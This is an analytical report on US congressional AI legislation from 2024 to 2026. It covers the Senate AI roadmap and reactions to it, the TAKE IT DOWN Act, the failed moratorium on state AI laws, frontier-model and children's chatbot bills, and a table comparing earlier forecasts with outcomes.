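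Only Congress could meet BPC's request for a comprehensive privacy law. BPC argued that AI would worsen existing privacy problems, and that developers and users of AI would face unanswered questions about liability until Congress addressed the data underlying AI. Romanoff had made a similar argument in his 2022 article. The senators said the law should cover data security, consumers' rights over their data and the companies that trade in it. Neither they nor BPC took a position on whether the law should override state privacy laws.

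BPC wanted any law that promoted medical AI to protect patients and ensure that systems use accurate data. It noted that regulators had rules for some medical uses of AI but no specific guidelines for generative AI. The Food and Drug Administration can issue guidance within its existing powers, but only Congress can extend those powers. BPC also asked lawmakers to look at AI in hospital and insurance administration, where responsibility for oversight was less clear.

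Romanoff does not appear to have commented on the forums or the roadmap under his own name. He testified less than two weeks before the seventh forum and did not mention the forums. He asked the senators for "a balanced approach" that curbs abuse and promotes useful applications, which is close to BPC's reason for praising the roadmap. The request to separate AI and IT budgets also fits his years of advising agencies on IT, but neither similarity shows that he wrote the statement.

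Romanoff had warned in his testimony about bias in training data. BPC's statement did not mention discrimination, although this was the main complaint of the roadmap's critics.

### Bias, civil rights and corporate power

In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected reactions to the roadmap from more than 20 people, most of them at advocacy groups and universities. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, found the word "bias" only three times, twice in the appendix. The senators wrote that "some have concerns" about unintended bias. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) thought this ignored well-documented harm, such as tenant-screening software that attributes criminal or eviction records to the wrong person because the names are similar.

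The senators partly addressed this by writing that civil rights and consumer protection laws must apply to AI, and that regulators should be able to get the information they need to enforce them. They also allowed for testing and transparency requirements on high-risk uses, case by case. But a person refused a flat because of a software error cannot easily challenge it without knowing that the landlord used the software. Venzke therefore wanted people to have a right to be told when such software is used and the option of having a human decide, along with compulsory audits. The senators left committees to decide whether any of these measures were necessary.

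Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that the roadmap began where major legislation often ends, "whittled down by compromise". Her criticism applies equally to BPC's method. A stronger bill would still have needed Republican votes, which is a good reason to compromise on a bill. But the roadmap needed no votes, so the senators could have described the protections they disagreed about and given the arguments on each side.

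Other critics thought the largest companies would benefit most. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, complained that the senators had not mentioned the concentration of the AI market and risked subsidising its richest firms. The senators did ask committees to consider the problems of start-ups, and supported a public computing resource for researchers who cannot match the industry's equipment. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supported the resource but also wanted rules against anticompetitive conduct. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute warned that the new spending could strengthen the companies that supply AI infrastructure. That risk would depend largely on whether the government built its own computers or rented capacity from those companies.

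Kak and West also called the forums "a stalling tactic". Committees had kept working, however. The civil rights leader Maya Wiley noted that the Senate Rules Committee took up three bills on AI and elections on the day the roadmap came out. The accusation is stronger against Schumer, because as majority leader he had great influence over which bills reached the floor, and he had spent almost a year on a process that produced no bills.

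### Licensing and a new regulator

Many of the roadmap's supporters liked what it left out. In *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the absence of a broad AI agency and of compulsory licences and audits. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, praised the senators for avoiding a "one-size-fits-all" regulator. Hodan Omaar, who had opposed a single regulator in 2023, thought Congress was learning from the European Union's mistake of putting strict rules ahead of innovation.

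Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who led an informal House group on AI, had raised a practical objection to licensing. He asked in Roll Call's *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US* (2023) whether a company that retrains a licensed system would need a new licence. Developers update their models often, so a licensing agency would need a rule about which changes require a new licence.

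IBM proposed legal liability as an alternative. Its vice-president Chris Padilla told Roll Call that courts should hold developers and users responsible for harm their systems cause. This would give companies a reason to be careful without requiring them to get permission first. Liability works less well when the damage is too great for any company to pay for, or when nobody can tell who caused it. The senators acknowledged that the varying autonomy of AI products makes it hard to assign responsibility.

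Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three other senators had proposed narrower regulation in April 2024. A federal body would enforce safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, but only for the largest and most advanced models. This limit addresses the complaint about a regulator for everything, but not Obernolte's question about retraining. The working group did not adopt the idea. The Center for AI Policy, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, concluded in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that the roadmap "has no destination".

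The senators gave existential risk more attention than the single mention Roll Call reported in the roadmap and its accompanying material. They asked committees to assess the likelihood and dangers of artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI with broad human-level abilities. They also wanted a framework for deciding when an AI system is dangerous enough to classify, modelled on the treatment of nuclear secrets. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, thought such proposals gave too much weight to "apocalyptic" risks.

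Supporters who welcomed the roadmap as a rejection of licensing may have read too much into it. The senators neither endorsed nor ruled out a regulator, and they asked committees to work out when a model should need evaluation before release. A committee could have used that request to justify a licensing bill.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by the John Locke Foundation, made an argument close to BPC's. He saw the roadmap as a real compromise between the parties and thought this could make AI rules more durable. Committees would first have to write those rules, and both chambers would have to pass them. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that Schumer planned to meet the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, to seek support in the House.

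AI legislation had poor prospects in 2024. Romney told Roll Call that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year because Congress moves "as slow as molasses", particularly before an election. Steptoe's *Sen. Schumer and Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Unveil AI Roadmap* said small AI provisions might be attached to must-pass bills, especially the annual defence bill. It said members would probably keep major provisions out for fear of endangering packages that had taken months to negotiate.

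## What Congress passed and left undone, 2024 to 2026

After the four senators published their roadmap, committees had about seven months to turn it into law before the 118th Congress ended. They approved several AI bills, but Congress enacted no general rules for AI companies. The next Congress passed a narrow law on intimate deepfakes and then argued for most of its term about whether to stop states from regulating AI.

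### The end of the 118th Congress

In April 2024 Congress seemed close to the privacy law that Romanoff and BPC both wanted. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a draft American Privacy Rights Act. It would have limited the personal data companies could collect and let people see, correct and delete their data. It would also have replaced most state privacy laws and let people sue over some violations.

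Those last two provisions had divided Congress for years. Many Republicans and business groups opposed the lawsuits, while Democrats from states with strong privacy laws, especially California, did not want to lose those laws. In June the sponsors removed sections on civil rights and on assessing algorithms. Civil rights groups withdrew their support, and House Republican leaders still opposed the bill. The House committee cancelled its markup on 27 June, minutes before it was due to start, and the bill expired with that Congress. BPC had asked for a privacy law in May without taking a position on state laws, one of the issues that stopped this bill.

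The Senate Commerce Committee approved a group of AI bills on 31 July 2024. They included the CREATE AI Act on research resources, John Thune's transparency bill, and the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the AI Safety Institute at NIST in law. None of the three became law. The research bills that Congress was focusing on by November also failed. They had bipartisan support but didn't get time on the Senate floor or a place in a larger package.

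Two of the three election bills that the Senate Rules Committee approved in May would have restricted deceptive AI-made material about candidates or required labels on political advertisements, but they also expired. The annual defence act of December 2024 did contain AI provisions, mostly about the Pentagon's own use of the technology, roughly as Steptoe's lawyers had expected.

On 17 December 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, published the House's counterpart to the roadmap, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Its members wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own industries and Congress to legislate in small steps, much as the House had suggested in its 2020 resolution. On state laws, they recommended studying the federal and state rules that already applied to AI. The report came less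 than three weeks before the Congress ended, too late for members to act on it.

Congress also fell well short of the senators' spending target of $32 billion a year. In March 2025 it extended most agencies' existing budgets through September, without the emergency AI money the senators had requested. That left NIST, which BPC had wanted Congress to fund, little room for new work.

Congress also acted less reliably on cybersecurity than Romanoff suggested in 2022, when he named it as an area of "broad support". A 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025 and revived it six weeks later, but only temporarily. Most members supported the law, but it expired during a dispute over other matters.

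### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main exception to this record is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote to deal with intimate images published without the subject's consent. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, and the Senate passed it unanimously in December. Congressional leaders then put it in a year-end spending package. After President-elect Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package, the leaders replaced it with a much shorter one, and the bill died. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025.

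This time the bill moved quickly. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or an AI-made forgery. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show, among other things, that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

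Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that host users' content to give victims a way to report an image, to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

Several features made the bill easier to pass than other AI bills. Almost every state already had a law against publishing real intimate images without consent, so Congress was extending a familiar offence to forgeries. It did not need to create an agency or pay for a large programme. The offence covers both real and forged images, so legislators could avoid much of the problem of defining synthetic media, which Romanoff had raised in 2023. A prosecutor does not have to prove which software made a picture. Congress also did not have to rewrite Section 230, because it gave platforms a separate duty to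 remove images.

Large technology companies supported the bill. Digital rights groups were the main opponents, and they feared that people would use the removal process against lawful material. A platform has only 48 hours to check a request and faces no penalty for removing too much. This objection is stronger against the removal rule than against the criminal offence, because a court has to examine the facts before it convicts anyone.

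BPC had called deepfakes the theme most likely to pass in state legislatures, and the first major federal AI law of this period was about deepfakes. But the election bills also concerned deepfakes, and they failed, so the category was too broad to predict which bills would pass. Few politicians will defend publishing a forged nude picture of a private person, whereas a rule on misleading campaign material limits political speech and affects the legislators' own campaigns.

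### The moratorium on state AI laws

Three days after Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the House voted to bar states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The provision was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package. Republicans were passing it through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve tax and spending measures by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

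People often called the proposal preemption, which means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. It was unusual because, as the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, explained, a moratorium only pauses the states' authority for a time and doesn't require Congress to set a federal standard. Many AI systems could have had no specific rules from either level of government for ten years.

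Technology companies argued that differing state laws would be costly to follow and would slow American developers. Opponents included many Republicans, among them state officials who had passed laws on deepfakes and children's safety. Senators tried a five-year version, but it also failed to gain support, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated that compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. She said Congress could not block state laws until it passed preemptive legislation such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

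Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, called the vote a clear rejection but saw lasting pressure to move authority from the states to Washington. The second point better fits what followed. The 99 votes overstate the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the provision once they knew it would lose.

That autumn, supporters tried again to pass a moratorium, this time through the annual defence bill. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, wrote on its blog that the attempt was unlikely to succeed, and Congress passed the bill in December without a moratorium. As Steptoe had warned in 2024, the defence bill is a poor place for a measure that could reduce support for the whole bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot override those laws by order,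 so a lasting federal replacement still needed an act of Congress.

### BPC's argument for federal standards

BPC took a position on preemption in *Eight Considerations to Shape the Future of AI Governance*, after a draft of that order leaked in November and before Trump signed it. BPC wrote that many senators had objected to "preemption without replacement" as well as to the moratorium's length. According to Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Policy Center notes*, which reproduces part of the article, BPC's main argument was that Congress can override state AI laws successfully only if it also sets clear national standards. BPC recommended limited preemption with rules on privacy, impact assessments, transparency and enforcement. It also wanted any moratorium to define exactly which laws it covered, its length and its exceptions.

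This was a stronger position than BPC took in 2020, when it favoured voluntary technical standards, and it answered a question BPC had left open in its response to the roadmap. Blackburn's reason for abandoning the compromise supports BPC's reading of the vote. Congress had no privacy law to offer in exchange for the states' powers, partly because it had failed to pass one in 2022 and 2024.

The Center for American Progress likewise thought that preemption worked best when it was narrow and came with strong federal protections. Its example was the Clean Air Act, whose federal standards set a baseline for the states. But companies that want one national rule gain much less from a baseline, because each state can still add to it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argued that a federal AI law must replace the states' rules with a single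 standard, since a patchwork is expensive and confusing. BPC's formula of preemption with standards leaves open whether a state could still pass a stricter law, which was the hardest part of the negotiations in 2026.

Romanoff had left BPC almost a year before the article appeared. Since joining ACM, he does not appear to have published his own views on the moratorium or the bills that followed. ACM's US Technology Policy Committee comments on federal policy, but its volunteer members decide its positions, so those positions are not evidence of what Romanoff thinks.

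### Bills on the most advanced models

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious attempt to combine preemption with standards. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted comments before formally introducing it as a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

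The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that, in return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice a year. Kelley (2026) noted in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the sponsors also wanted to write existing federal AI programmes into law.

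House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer groups attacked the suspension of state laws, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. So BPC was right that preemption needed standards to be acceptable, but these standards were not enough. The reaction also shows that a bipartisan label can mean little, since Trahan's support made the draft bipartisan without winning her party's support.

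Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Trahan was one of its five original co-sponsors. The bill covers the developers of the most advanced models and puts heavier duties on larger companies. Its requirements include risk management plans, independent audits, reports of serious incidents, and model cards, which are public descriptions of a model and its limits. The sponsors also wanted uniform national rules on these subjects, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

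The FRONTIER Act was easier to sponsor because it covers only the most powerful models, a limit that Mitt Romney and others had proposed without success in 2024. Its reliance on audits and reporting also partly addresses Obernolte's old objection to licensing. A company can release an updated model without waiting for a new licence, although auditors would still need to know which changes require a new assessment.

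Trahan released a summary of her updated bill on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. That left about six weeks of the Congress to finish the text and get it through both chambers. Cantwell had published a separate framework for frontier AI by October. A final vote on any of these plans before January looked very unlikely.

### Chatbots and children

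Legislators got further with protections for children. In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it on a party-line vote. The bill would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and to provide parental controls for services including AI chatbots.

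Its Republican sponsor, Brett Guthrie, then reached a compromise with the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone. They added privacy protections for minors and changed the preemption provision so that states could pass stricter laws. Pallone called the result "a floor, not the ceiling". The House passed the bill on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. With 384 members voting, the bill needed 256 votes, more than Republicans alone could have supplied.

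Blackburn, Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal opposed the House bill because they wanted platforms to have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent harms to children such as eating disorders and depression. This duty is the central requirement of Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act. A Senate committee approved the latest version of the act on 5 August, Campbell (2026) reported in *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*. The committee approved four children's safety measures that day, including the act, and together they also covered AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

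Senators made several other proposals for chatbots. In June, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act out of concern for children who rely on chatbots for emotional support and companionship. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the bill as a comprehensive framework. In July, News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported on a bill from Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, that would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic exchanges with minors.

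Civil liberties groups objected to much of this. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the KIDS Act would push platforms to check everyone's age, because they could be liable for users they know to be minors. These checks could involve collecting identity documents or scanning faces, which would add to the privacy problem that other parts of the bill try to reduce. Mullin (2026) also opposed a separate chatbot bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, though he thought it sensible for Congress to hold hearings on children's use of AI.

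Protecting children online had bipartisan support in both the House and the Senate, but the two chambers' bills set different standards for the main legal duty. They have until 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, to settle the difference.

### Prospects for the next Congress

McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found in September that members had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not act quickly. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

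Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027 in the November elections (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). They will choose which bills get hearings and floor time, but they will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate and will face a president who prefers light regulation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argued that the threat of a veto could lead to a modest law that deals with the main concerns. It could equally lead to no law, because Democrats may prefer to keep strong state rules rather than trade them for a weak federal one.

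Preemption remained unsettled in December. A Utah legislator, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about it at a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

### Priorities and forecasts compared with outcomes

Some entries below are requests rather than predictions, so Congress's failure to act on them does not show that they were wrong.

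| Priority or forecast | Source | What happened | Does the evidence bear it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national privacy law has "broad support" | Romanoff, 2022 | Bills failed in 2022 and 2024 | Only for the goal; members disagreed about lawsuits and state laws |
| Cybersecurity has "broad support" | Romanoff, 2022 | A major 2015 law lapsed for six weeks in 2025 | Partly; support did not guarantee timely renewal |
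| Research funding has "broad support" | Romanoff, 2022 | Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act but did not fully fund it | Yes for authorizing programmes, less so for paying for them |
| Deepfake bills are the most likely to pass | BPC, 2023, about the states | Congress passed a law on intimate deepfakes; election bills failed | Yes for intimate images, not for deepfakes in general |
| Congress will pass narrow fixes, not a package | Klon Kitchen, 2023 | The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed; no comprehensive law did | Yes |
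| Congress should fund NIST to carry out the roadmap | BPC, 2024 | Congress mostly extended existing budgets for 2025 | A request, which Congress did not meet that year |
| Must-pass bills may carry small AI measures but not major ones | Steptoe, 2024 | The 2024 defence act had AI provisions; the 2025 one left out the moratorium | Yes |
| Preemption will succeed only with federal standards | BPC, 2025 | The Senate rejected a moratorium without standards; a 2026 draft with standards also met strong opposition | Consistent so far, but standards alone were not enough |
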